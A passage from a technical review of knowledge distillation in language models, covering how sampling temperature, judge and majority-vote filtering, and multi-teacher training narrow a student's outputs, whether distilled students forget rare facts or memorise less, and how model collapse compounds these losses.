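| Student, no distillation | 14.7 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, teacher's token probabilities | 15.4 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, teacher's beam-search output | 18.9 | 22.7 | 16.9% |
| Student, both | 18.7 | 10.9 | 4.1% |

Training on beam-search output made the student translate better than its teacher under greedy decoding. It also made the student put thirteen times as much probability on its most probable translation as the teacher did, and nearly tripled its perplexity on human translations. Kim and Rush attributed the student's success to this narrowing, since a small network then doesn't waste capacity on the whole space of translations. But adding the teacher's token probabilities undid most of the rise in perplexity and lowered the BLEU score by 0.2 points (last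 row), which suggests that most of the narrowing was unnecessary.

These were small networks of an older design. A sentence usually has many equally good translations, so losing most of them did little harm. The loss would matter more if the alternatives were different opinions.

### Varying only the temperature

Developers now mostly use random samples instead of beam search. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, measured how sampling temperature affects the student's precision and recall. Precision is the average log-probability that a reference model gives to the student's output, and recall, a kind of coverage, is the average log-probability that the student gives to the reference model's output. For both, higher (closer to zero) is better.

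Cha and Cho started with a toy dataset of eight separate clusters of points on a plane. The teacher was a mixture of four Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds), each covering about two clusters, and the student had only one Gaussian. When the student learned directly from the data, it centred its cloud on the empty space in the middle, with a precision of −20.26 and a recall of −2.64. They then sharpened the teacher's weights on its four Gaussians, originally 0.15, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.33, by raising them to the power of 100 and rescaling. Almost all the teacher's samples now came from the heaviest Gaussian. The student trained on these samples covered about three of the eight clusters, which raised its precision to −0.70 and lowered its recall to −42.45.

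A power of 100 is equivalent to a temperature of 0.01, far below what developers normally use. The toy example illustrates the mechanism well, but it can't be used to estimate how much narrowing to expect from ordinary distillation.

The language-model experiment is more useful here. Its reference model was the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, an open family of small models. The reference model generated ten million texts of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 1.0, all beginning with the word "The". Cha and Cho trained a 360-million-parameter teacher from scratch on these texts, used it to generate ten million texts at each of four temperatures, and trained a new 135-million-parameter student on each set. They trained a fifth student directly on the reference model's texts.

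| Source of the student's training text | Precision | Recall (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, temperature 1.0 | −5.596 | −4.012 |
| Teacher, temperature 1.0 | −4.521 | −4.045 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.95 | −3.728 | −4.086 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.875 | −2.242 | −4.242 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.8 | −0.789 | −4.347 |

At a temperature of 1.0, coverage was 0.033 lower when the student learned from the teacher instead of the reference model, meaning that the student gave a typical token of the reference text about 3% less probability. At 0.8, coverage was 0.335 lower, or about 28% less probability. Around nine-tenths of the loss at 0.8 was therefore due to the lower temperature, and only a tenth was due to learning from the teacher. Judging by Cha and Cho's own figures, the trade-off between precision and coverage seems mostly to explain what low-temperature sampling does, although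 they present it as an explanation of why distillation works. At 1.0, precision improved by more than a point with almost no loss of coverage.

The loss of coverage is consistent with Zucchet and Linderman's entropy identity for forward KL, because the low temperature narrows the teacher's distribution before the student learns from it. At a temperature of 0.8, the entropy of the street teacher's answers drops from 1.16 bits to 0.98. If a divergence of 0.1 bits remains after training, the student's entropy is 1.08 bits, which is higher than its training data's but lower than the original teacher's.

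Like average KL, recall barely changes when rare answers are lost. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the student makes it a thousand times rarer, recall falls by about 0.00007. The small loss at 1.0 is therefore good evidence that the bulk of the distribution survived, but it provides little evidence about the far tail. Cha and Cho acknowledge that the experiment covers only pre-training. Its reference is also another model, so it can't show how well any of the students covered human writing.

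### Does a low temperature at least give better students?

Yan and colleagues at Alibaba found that sampling at a low temperature often made students less accurate, even though higher precision is a reason to do it. They had a 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI write 50,000 mathematics solutions at temperature 0.6 and another 50,000 at 1.0, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on each set. On the 2025 AIME problems, the student scored 71.9% with the 0.6 data and 76.1% with the 1.0 data. On the 2024 problems, the scores were 81.7% and 83.1%. With a different teacher and 25,000 solutions, the student trained at the higher temperature scored 3.9 points higher on the 2024 problems but 1.1 points lower on the 2025 ones.

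Using both gave the best results. Training on 50,000 solutions sampled at 0.6 and then 50,000 sampled at 1.0 gave scores of 85.2% and 81.3% on the two years' problems, compared with 83.1% and 78.9% for 100,000 solutions sampled at 1.0. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the student learning easy patterns before rare ones, and cite its higher training loss on the 1.0 data as a sign that those solutions were hard to learn. But more varied text has a higher minimum loss even for a perfect student, which weakens that evidence.

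Developers of reasoning models therefore have little reason to accept the narrowing that comes with sampling at low temperatures. This might not hold for factual questions and chat, because an unusual reply there is more likely to be a mistake that nobody checks.

### Answers the teacher never happens to write

Even at a temperature of 1.0, a rare answer may fail to come up. If an answer has probability $p$, each sample misses it with probability $1-p$, so the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is

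$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If the teacher gives an answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance that it never appears is 37% in 100,000 samples and 5% in 300,000. In general, a developer needs about $3/p$ samples for a 95% chance of seeing an answer with probability $p$ at least once.

Lower temperatures make this much worse. At a temperature of 0.8, the same answer has a probability of about 1 in 1.5 million, so a set of 300,000 samples has an 82% chance of missing it. It would take about 4.4 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

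The $n$ in the formula counts only samples where the answer could have come up. Yan and colleagues trained their final model on 448,000 samples of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, none of which would help it learn an unusual view on town planning. If a general dataset has 1,000 prompts on a subject and one answer to each, a view that the teacher expresses once in a thousand replies on average has a 37% chance of being absent, however large the rest of the dataset is.

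Sampling can lose many individual rare answers while their combined share stays about the same. Suppose there are 10,000 rare answers with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, together making up 10% of the teacher's output. A set of 100,000 samples will miss about 3,700 of them, but rare answers will still make up about 10% of the set because some of the others appear more than once. A developer who checked only the total number of rare answers would not detect the loss.

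A student may still be able to produce an answer that is missing from its training data, especially if it learned the answer in pre-training. But wherever that answer could have come next, training raises the probability of the token the teacher sampled and lowers the probability of the others. Fine-tuning therefore tends to make an unsampled answer rarer, even when the teacher's samples omitted it only by chance.

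Different students can also inherit the same gaps. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy that distillation uses, the teacher generated each dataset once, and students of every size trained on the same copy. Reusing data saves a lot of computation, but every student misses any answer that the teacher didn't generate in that one pass. Comparing the students with each other would not reveal the loss.

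### Filtering by a judge

Developers rarely train on everything the teacher writes. They remove answers that are wrong, repetitive or cut off, and often use another model to score the rest. If $a_i$ is the share of answers of type $i$ that pass the filter, the new shares are

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,a_i}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of replies that say A or B but only 40% of those that say C. The accepted replies are then 56%, 16% and 4% of the original total, which rescales to 74/21/5. A stricter judge that accepted 40%, 40% and 20% would produce the same shares, so a filter's overall rejection rate doesn't indicate how much it distorts them. Filtering also adds to the loss from low-temperature sampling. If the teacher is sampled at temperature 0.8 and the first judge then filters its replies, the shares become 80/17/3.5, and C ("weekends only") has lost about two-thirds of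 its share before the student starts training.

Some filters choose the best of several candidates instead of accepting or rejecting each one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) models this as a random choice among $K$ candidates that favours higher-scoring ones. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) shows that when $K$ is large, one round of selection multiplies the probability of an answer with score $r$ by $e^{r}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a judge scores C 0.69 points below the other answers, C's weight relative to them halves, which again gives 74/21/5.

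Falahati and colleagues propose using two judges with different preferences and picking one at random for each selection. Suppose the second judge scores C 0.69 points above the others. Alone, it would raise C's share from 10% to 18%. If each judge makes half the selections, C ends up with about 12%. If the second judge makes only one in five, C gets 8%, compared with 5% under the first judge alone. They focus mainly on the effects over many rounds, but the benefit appears in the first.

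A judge can only choose from what the teacher has written. If one selection in ten goes to a judge who always picks C when it is available, a very large pool of candidates guarantees C a tenth of the training data. With four candidates, the chance that at least one is C is only 34%, so C's guaranteed share falls to about 3%.

Some evidence suggests that real judges have uneven preferences of this kind. Developers train reward models to score text the way human raters would. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 US opinion-survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched Southerners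 with less formal education best, and did worse with some religious groups and people at the political extremes. So a developer who adds a second reward model for balance may well get one that leans the same way.

The evidence on dialect is less clear. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 reward models pairs of texts, with one version in mainstream American English and one in African American Language. When software had produced the African American Language version, all 17 models preferred the mainstream one. When people had written both versions, six models preferred the mainstream text, nine preferred the African American Language text, and two showed no significant preference. Speakers who rated the software's output found it only moderately natural, so some of the apparent bias may be a reaction to awkward writing.

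Neither study trained a student on text that the reward models had selected. The studies' results make unequal acceptance rates plausible but do not show how large the effect on a student would be.

### Filtering by majority vote

A developer without a trusted judge can ask the teacher the same question several times and keep the most common answer. For questions of opinion, this is close to greedy decoding. If the street teacher is asked sixteen times, the most common answer is A about 99% of the time, B nearly all the rest of the time, and C almost never.

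*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) used sixteen votes in this way to train models that judge answers to questions about images. The majority answer became the preferred example and a different answer, chosen at random, became the worse one, so the judges learned to mark minority answers down. On two reasoning benchmarks, this worked better than keeping only questions where the known correct answer was available as the preferred example, partly because it yielded more training data. Penalizing minority answers to get more data makes sense for questions with one right answer, but not for contested ones.

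For factual questions, a vote helps when the teacher is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for questions with two possible answers. If the teacher gives the correct one with probability $\rho$, the chance that $m$ votes disagree with the teacher's true majority is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

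When the teacher is right 30% of the time, a vote among 64 samples picks the wrong answer at least 99.4% of the time, and adding more samples makes that error even more likely. Without the vote, 30% of the training examples would have been correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities became much more common as questions got harder.

Filters can preserve variety if developers design them to. In *SPARQ* (2025), selecting synthetic mathematics problems for quality improved results on problems like those in the training data, while selecting for diversity improved results on unfamiliar ones. Selecting for both worked best. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) scored synthetic mathematics datasets separately for how closely they resembled a reference set and how well they covered it. The datasets resembled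 the reference set about equally, but models trained on the less diverse ones were less accurate. A filter that checks only whether each example looks good would not have distinguished these datasets.

Diversity filters need broad reference data, though. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes organisations that each hold a small part of the data and keep synthetic examples that resemble their own. Such a filter treats valid examples of kinds the organisation rarely sees as errors, and the problem is worst where real data is scarcest.

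### One teacher or several?

Using several teachers should help if their gaps differ. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this with about 13,500 prompts from Dolly, a collection of questions and requests with answers written by people. One Llama 3.1 model answered every prompt for the single-source data, while Llama and three models from other families answered a quarter each for the multi-source data, so the amount of data stayed the same. They repeated this with small teachers (7 to 10 billion parameters), medium ones (70 to 123 billion) and large ones (above 400 billion where the size is public). The students they fine-tuned were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

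They then measured the students' perplexity on human answers that they had held back.

| Student and size of teachers | No fine-tuning | One teacher | Four teachers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B student, small teachers | 8.33 | 11.04 | 6.88 | 4.34 |
| 70B student, small teachers | 5.94 | 6.88 | 5.11 | 3.68 |
| 70B student, medium teachers | 5.94 | 5.86 | 4.42 | 3.68 |
| 70B student, large teachers | 5.94 | 5.71 | 4.86 | 3.68 |

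Students trained on samples from four teachers did better than those trained on samples from one in every row of the table, and students trained on human answers did much better than both. Fine-tuning on samples from a single small teacher made the student worse at predicting human text, while larger single teachers made little difference. With four teachers, medium ones did better than large ones, so a larger teacher isn't consistently better.

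The results for the students' own writing were more mixed. The 70-billion-parameter student's wording varied more across different replies with four teachers than with one, and the difference grew with the teachers' size, from 56.2 against 55.1 with small teachers to 61.7 against 57.2 with large ones. The 8-billion-parameter student's wording varied slightly less with four teachers (53.0) than with one (53.7). There were no significant differences in variety of meaning, measured by how far apart the replies were in a semantic space.

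That last finding is consistent with how averaging works. If each teacher answers the same number of prompts, a view's share of the combined data is the average of its shares across the teachers. If one teacher says "weekends only" 10% of the time and three never do, the mixture says it 2.5% of the time. That is more often than any of the three would say it, but less often than the first teacher does. If all four learned much the same opinions from similar data, mixing their samples varies the wording but not the opinions.

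The comparison has other limits. The single teacher and its student were always both Llama models, and in two of the four rows they were the same model. Some of the benefit of four teachers may therefore come from including a different model family, which a single teacher from outside the Llama family could also have done. Schaffelder and Gatt caution that they can't separate the effect of diversity from that of mixing different styles. They also removed outliers before averaging perplexity, which makes the averages more stable but excludes the human answers with the highest perplexity, which are the most relevant to the tail.

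A student trained on samples from several teachers can at first be less accurate than a student trained on samples from one. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) compared the two approaches on two sets of telecommunications problems. Immediately after fine-tuning, the model with several teachers scored 68% and 42%, while the model with one teacher scored 72% and 59%, so a developer who stopped there would have picked the single teacher. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model with several teachers was ahead, scoring 75% on both sets, compared with 65.2% and 72.9% for the other model. The developers had also prompted the teachers differently for the two training datasets, so the number of teachers may not explain the whole reversal.

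## Do distilled students forget rare facts?

A distilled student usually recalls fewer facts than its teacher, but small models recall fewer facts than large ones with or without distillation. In measurements so far, students mostly recall only slightly fewer facts than models of the same size trained on the same text without a teacher. The missing facts are mainly ones the student was slower to learn.

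### Why small models miss rare facts

Language models need to see most facts many times to learn them. Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pre-training documents that mentioned the people, places or things in a question together with those in its answer. Accuracy rose with the number of documents, and their experiments indicated that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on questions with few relevant documents, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer such questions well.

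Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and scored the accuracy of the details. Their formula is

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the other three letters are fitted constants. It accounted for 60% of the variation in quality among 16 models from four families. Near the middle of the curve, a model with a tenth of the parameters scored about 0.22 lower in most families, while a topic with a tenth of the publications lowered the score by only about 0.08. By that rough estimate, shrinking a model tenfold does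 as much damage as making a topic several hundred times more obscure.

Size matters because a model's storage is limited. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates that a language model can hold 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a founding year takes about 9 bits, even when the model can already place it within a 500-year span, and reasoning can't supply them. Li tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions of this kind in seven tiers of obscurity. The fitted trends imply the following losses for a model with a tenth of the parameters.

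| Tier of questions | Expected drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7 points |
| 2 | 14 points |
| 3 | 28 points |
| 4 | 30 points |
| 5 | 22 points |
| 6 | 8 points |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 points |

A small student should fall furthest behind its teacher on moderately obscure facts, because both models know the famous ones and neither knows many of the most obscure. Li's question tiers measure popularity only indirectly, though, because Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models, from small to very large, could answer them.

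A fact can be rare even if its subject is famous. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's test, models answered 73% of questions about names correctly but only 47% of questions about years. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of documents may name a well-known bridge, but few mention when it opened. Missing knowledge can also be hard to notice, because models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years instead of abstaining.

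These gaps may affect some groups more than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists cultural knowledge among the kinds of knowledge that models keep failing on even as their average performance improves.

Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models knew about as many facts as older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. Google and Alibaba released distilled models in that period, so if distillation erased a large share of what a model could store, newer small models should have scored below older ones. This is only weak evidence against a large loss, because Li didn't separate distilled models from others, and better training data could have hidden a loss. A cluster of small Qwen models did score like models 30–40% of their size, possibly because of distillation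 or the text they trained on.

### The same text with and without a teacher

He and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using the OLMo-2 family. In their pre-training experiments, a one-billion-parameter student started from random weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. In their mid-training experiments, the student started from a released checkpoint that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and was trained on 60 billion more. Both stages used the same mixture of web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, mathematics and instructions, so the choice of text can't explain any difference between them. The teachers were OLMo-2 assistants with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

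He and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's probabilities, with weight $\alpha$, and to predict the actual next token, with weight $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\alpha = 1$ gives pure distillation. They tested five values of $\alpha$ in both KL directions and measured recall on three sets of open-ended questions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

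In pre-training, a moderate weight on forward KL generally improved both reasoning and recall over ordinary training, with teachers of all three sizes. Larger weights reduced recall, especially with reverse KL. In mid-training, distillation still improved reasoning, but no combination of teacher, weight and KL direction beat ordinary training on recall. A smaller experiment with another model family, SmolLM2, showed the same pattern, with noisier results.

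The table shows average recall across the three question sets for students with the seven-billion-parameter teacher and $\alpha = 0.5$. The last row shows Switch Distillation, a new method that He and colleagues designed to fix the problem.

| Student's mid-training | Before | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 27.2% | 30.3% | 27.5% |
| Forward KL | 27.2% | 29.0% | 27.4% |
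| Reverse KL | 27.2% | 28.5% | 27.2% |
| Switch Distillation | 27.2% | 29.3% | 28.2% |

The distilled students did not forget overall, but they learned more slowly than with ordinary training. Compared with the "before" column, forward KL raised recall by 1.8 points and ordinary training raised it by 3.1. A distilled student could still have forgotten some individual facts if it learned more new ones.

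The teacher scored 41.5%, 12.5 points more than the forward KL student after mid-training. But the undistilled student was also 11.2 points behind the teacher, so distillation accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

### How an uncertain teacher slows learning

He and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the teacher's uncertainty. They sorted factual questions into five equal groups by the entropy of the seven-billion-parameter teacher's prediction for the first token of the answer. They counted a fact as learned if the student's top guess for that token was right. By the end of ordinary pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the group where it was least certain. The facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore mostly ones on which the teacher gave little guidance.

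Let $s$ be the student's probability for the correct answer and $t$ the teacher's. Ordinary training pushes the correct answer up with a strength of $1-s$. Leaving out temperature, mixing in forward KL changes this to

$$(1-\alpha)(1-s) + \alpha(t-s) = (1-s) - \alpha(1-t)$$

so the push weakens in proportion to the probability that the teacher gives to wrong answers. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the student gives the correct year of a treaty a probability of 5%. Ordinary training pushes with a strength of 0.95. If the teacher gives the correct year 90%, the push is still 0.90, but if the teacher gives it 10%, the push drops to 0.50. He and colleagues measured a similar reduction. For the facts on which the teacher was least certain, the push was about half as strong as in ordinary training, which is roughly what remains when the teacher contributes nothing.

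The push can become negative. If the student gives the correct year a 60% probability and the teacher gives it 10%, the strength is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, and training makes the right answer less likely. Distillation could erase a fact this way if the student had learned it better than the teacher had. He and colleagues point out this possibility, but the rising averages suggest it wasn't the usual outcome.

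In pre-training, the student still has to learn the easy facts, and the teacher is confident about them. Students distilled with forward KL did better than undistilled ones on the two groups of facts where the teacher was most certain, but the advantage disappeared as the teacher's certainty fell. Better average recall during pre-training is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned rare facts.

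A teacher's uncertainty is only a rough measure of a fact's rarity. Teachers are probably less certain about rare facts, but entropy can also be high because an answer has several acceptable wordings, and He and colleagues didn't count how often each fact appeared in the training text. Their scores on individual benchmarks also don't show that harder questions suffered more. The forward KL student trailed the undistilled one by 2.8 points on TriviaQA and by only 0.3 points on SimpleQA, but even the teacher scored just 10.6% on SimpleQA, which left little room for a gap.

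### Using the teacher only where it is certain

Switch Distillation ranks the tokens in each training batch by the teacher's entropy. On the 20% where the teacher is most certain, the student matches the teacher with reverse KL. On the rest, it trains on the actual text, as in ordinary training. Its reasoning scores averaged 44.7%, compared with 26.1% for ordinary training and 36.1% for forward KL. Its recall was 1.0 point below ordinary training, while forward KL's was 1.3 points below. In the SmolLM2 experiment, Switch Distillation beat ordinary training on both reasoning and recall.

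How the tokens were chosen mattered a lot. One variant also distilled 20% of tokens, but picked them from those where the teacher's top guess was correct. Its student's TriviaQA score fell from 52.5% before mid-training to 44.5% after. Unlike the other mid-training results, this was a substantial loss of facts the student could previously recall.

Another variant kept the original choice of tokens but trained the student on the teacher's top guess instead of its full probabilities. This raised average factual recall to 30.6%, slightly above ordinary training, but lowered reasoning scores by 6.4 points.

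He and colleagues then put every student through the same post-training, without further distillation, and the gap in recall closed. With the seven-billion-parameter teacher, the remaining differences weren't statistically significant. The gap closed mainly because the undistilled student lost more, 2.8 points compared with 1.6 for the forward KL student and 1.1 for the Switch Distillation student. It finished barely above its level before mid-training. In this study, ordinary post-training caused more measurable forgetting than standard distillation, even though the researchers had lowered the learning rate in fine-tuning to limit forgetting.

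### Teaching facts the student has never seen

In He and colleagues' experiments, the training text contained the facts, so the student could learn them without the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested whether a student can learn a fact from the teacher's probabilities alone.

Tang and Yang used random lookup tables as artificial facts. Each table assigns a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model can't work out an entry from the others and has to memorise it. A question applies one table to two four-digit numbers, one position at a time. They trained students from three model families on 20 such tables and on chains of operations, in which each step uses the previous result. They then trained one kind of teacher on five more tables, and another on branching calculations, which require keeping earlier results and combining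 them later. The teachers had the same architecture as their students, so the students had enough capacity for the new facts.

After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, students solved 79.1% of branching calculations with structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher lacked the skill. Students whose teacher had the extra tables answered only 13.1% of single questions about those tables and 0.5% of seven-step chains that used them.

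The chain result adds little to the evidence, because errors compound. A student that got each step right half the time would complete fewer than 1% of seven-step chains. The 13.1% may also understate what students learned, since an answer counts only if all four digits are right. Qwen3-4B scored 10.95%, which would mean it recalled about 58% of individual table entries correctly if errors in the four digits were independent. They may not be, but in one of Tang and Yang's examples, a student answered 0135 instead of 8135, getting three digits right.

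Switching to forward KL raised Qwen3-4B's score from 10.95% to 54.10% and Gemma-2-2B's from 32.95% to 94.10%. Under forward KL, whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's made almost no difference to how well it learned facts. Reverse KL is slow here because the student gives the correct token almost no probability, which is also why it is slow to restore answers a student has nearly dropped.

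Some mixtures of forward and reverse KL have the same weakness. Jin and colleagues' method, which adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain, reached 13.7% for Qwen3-4B. It helps little here because the teacher is certain of the new facts, even though the student lacks them. ToDi, which adjusts the mixture separately for each token in the vocabulary, reached 64.3%.

In He and colleagues' mid-training, by contrast, the two KL directions differed by only half a point on recall, probably because half of the objective was still ordinary prediction of text that contained the facts. A developer who distils without such text has much more reason to worry about which KL direction to use.

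Tang and Yang also tested real facts, using 809 questions about events and other information from 2026. They fine-tuned a Qwen3-4B teacher on the answers, which raised its score to 84.55%, then distilled it into a student, whose score went from 11.25% to 9.64%. This 13-question drop could easily be chance, so the result shows that the student failed to learn the facts, not that it forgot any. The same procedure with a mathematics teacher raised the student's score on competition problems from 17.41% to 23.88%. Tang and Yang used only reverse KL in these tests, so we don't know whether forward KL would also help with real facts.

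The experiments were designed to test whether students learn new facts, so they give only indirect evidence about forgetting. The student solved 79.1% of the branching calculations, which used tables it already knew, and that score requires nearly every lookup to be right. Those facts clearly survived distillation, although the student kept practising them in the training questions. Facts that never came up in those questions would be a harder test.

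Sample-based distillation of reasoning also seems to teach methods more than facts. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained students on long mathematics solutions written by a Qwen3-4B teacher. Students trained only on solutions with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained only on correct ones. Even on the training problems, a four-billion-parameter student improved by 21.5 points after training on wrong solutions, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct ones. A student trained this way probably gets most of its factual knowledge from its own pre-training, so the teacher's broader knowledge is a poor guide to the student's.

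### When memorising less is both good and bad

Distilled students differ sharply from undistilled models in how much of their training text they can reproduce word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages of web text. They then trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on the same passages, one with forward KL distillation from the large model and one without a teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They repeated the comparison with two other model families.

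| Share of passages memorised | Distilled student | Same-size model without distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |

The distilled student memorised less than half as much as the undistilled model in every family, and was slightly better at predicting new text. It inherited almost nothing of what only the teacher had memorised. In the Pythia experiment, the student could recite just 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher could recite and the undistilled model could not. Distillation also reduced memorisation in a smaller pre-training experiment, from 0.27% to 0.06%.

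Borkar and colleagues attribute this to soft targets. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the actual next token towards 100%, even in a passage that a small model predicts poorly. Distillation pushes the student only towards the teacher's probabilities. Where the student can't match them, it can stay uncertain instead of memorising the passage. Both other models had also memorised 676 of the 706 passages that the student memorised. These shared passages tended to compress well, which is typical of repetitive, predictable text.

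Borkar and colleagues found that sample-based and logit distillation produced about the same overall rate of memorisation, but the sample-based student inherited 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for the logit-distilled student. In sample-based distillation, the teacher continued each passage with its most likely tokens. When the teacher had memorised a passage, it reproduced the original text, and the student then trained on it as ordinary text.

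Less memorisation improves privacy. If an unusual passage contains someone's home address, a student that can't recite it is safer to release. But the training objective doesn't distinguish that passage from the only surviving account of a flood in a small village, so the same change could also remove knowledge found nowhere else in the training text.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, showed that memorising unusual examples can be useful to image classifiers. They counted a training image as memorised if the network was much more likely to label it correctly when it was in the training set than when it was left out. Removing the most heavily memorised third of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reduced accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. They also found 1,462 test images,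 about 3% of the total, on which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of these test images, accuracy depended on a single training image.

However, a student that can't recite the account of the village's flood word for word might still know when it happened. Borkar and colleagues tested exact and near-exact recitation, not factual questions, so their results don't mean that distilled students know half as many rare facts. He and colleagues found differences of one or two points in their recall tests, which suggests that distillation removes far more verbatim text than factual knowledge.

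### The missing test

The most informative experiment would ask a teacher, its distilled student and an undistilled model of the student's size the same factual questions, and sort the questions by how often the training text mentions the answer. Few studies make this comparison. The study by He and colleagues used all three kinds of model but sorted facts by the teacher's certainty. Li and Smith and colleagues graded questions or topics by obscurity, but compared models of different sizes rather than training methods.

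Image classification offers a closer match. *SiNGER* (2025) proposes a way to distil large vision models and tests it on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species have far fewer pictures than others. The teacher's uncertainty rose most on the rare species. The student gained less on iNaturalist than in other tests, and was occasionally less accurate than an equally small network trained without distillation. This fits He and colleagues' explanation, though choosing among known species is a very different task from recalling a date, as a language model might have to.

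The experiment looks feasible for language models. OLMo-2's training text is public, so researchers could count the documents relevant to each question, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and then test students like those of He and colleagues. If Li's tiers and the teacher-uncertainty explanation are both right, distillation should hurt recall of moderately rare facts the most. These facts are common enough for a small model to learn on its own, but rare enough that the teacher is unsure of them.

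## What happens when models learn from model output again and again?

A distilled student can become the next teacher, and its output can end up on the web, where developers collect text for later models. If each generation loses a little of the tail, the losses compound. Researchers call this model collapse. In most of their experiments, they train a model on text from its own previous version. This setup resembles sample-based distillation with a student as large as its teacher.

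Rare answers can disappear over repeated rounds of training on model output for two reasons, which need different remedies. Each round may favour common answers (bias), or a finite sample may happen to miss the rare ones (chance).

### Bias lowers a rare answer's share every round

Suppose a developer samples the street teacher at a temperature of 0.8, trains a student that learns the sampled shares exactly, then repeats the process with each student as the next teacher. "Weekends only" drops from 10% to 6.8% in the first round, 4.0% in the second and 2.0% in the third. After ten rounds, its probability is about 1 in 74 million. Each round applies the exponent of 1.25 again, so the total exponent after $k$ rounds is $1.25^k$. Three rounds at 0.8 therefore have the same effect as one round at 0.51.

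Larger datasets don't help. A billion replies per round would only make each student's copy of the distorted shares more exact.

### Chance can remove an answer for good

At a temperature of 1.0 and with no filter, sampling is unbiased, so a view's expected share stays the same from round to round. But suppose a view has a 1% share and each student learns from 100 replies written by the model before it. On average, one of those replies will contain the view, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If none do, a student that learns only from the counts gives the view zero probability and never writes it, so no later student can learn it. The chance that the view has vanished is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Its average share across many such chains of models is still 1%, because it has become much more common in a few of them.

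Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that one answer eventually gets all the probability. Each answer's chance of being that one equals its original share, so the 1% view has a 99% chance of disappearing.

Replies lose variety slowly when datasets are large. If each round has $M$ samples, the chance that two random replies differ shrinks on average by a factor of $1-1/M$ per round. That chance halves in 69 rounds with 100 samples and in almost 700,000 rounds with a million. Rare items disappear much sooner. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the time until a word is forgotten is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text, so a word that appeared ten times would last about a tenth as long as one that appeared a hundred times.

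These calculations treat a model as a table of counts. A real language model never gives a token exactly zero probability and may still retain a view from pre-training, so a view's disappearance is less final than in these calculations. But if a view's probability falls to one in a billion, a dataset of a million replies will almost certainly omit it.

### The original experiment

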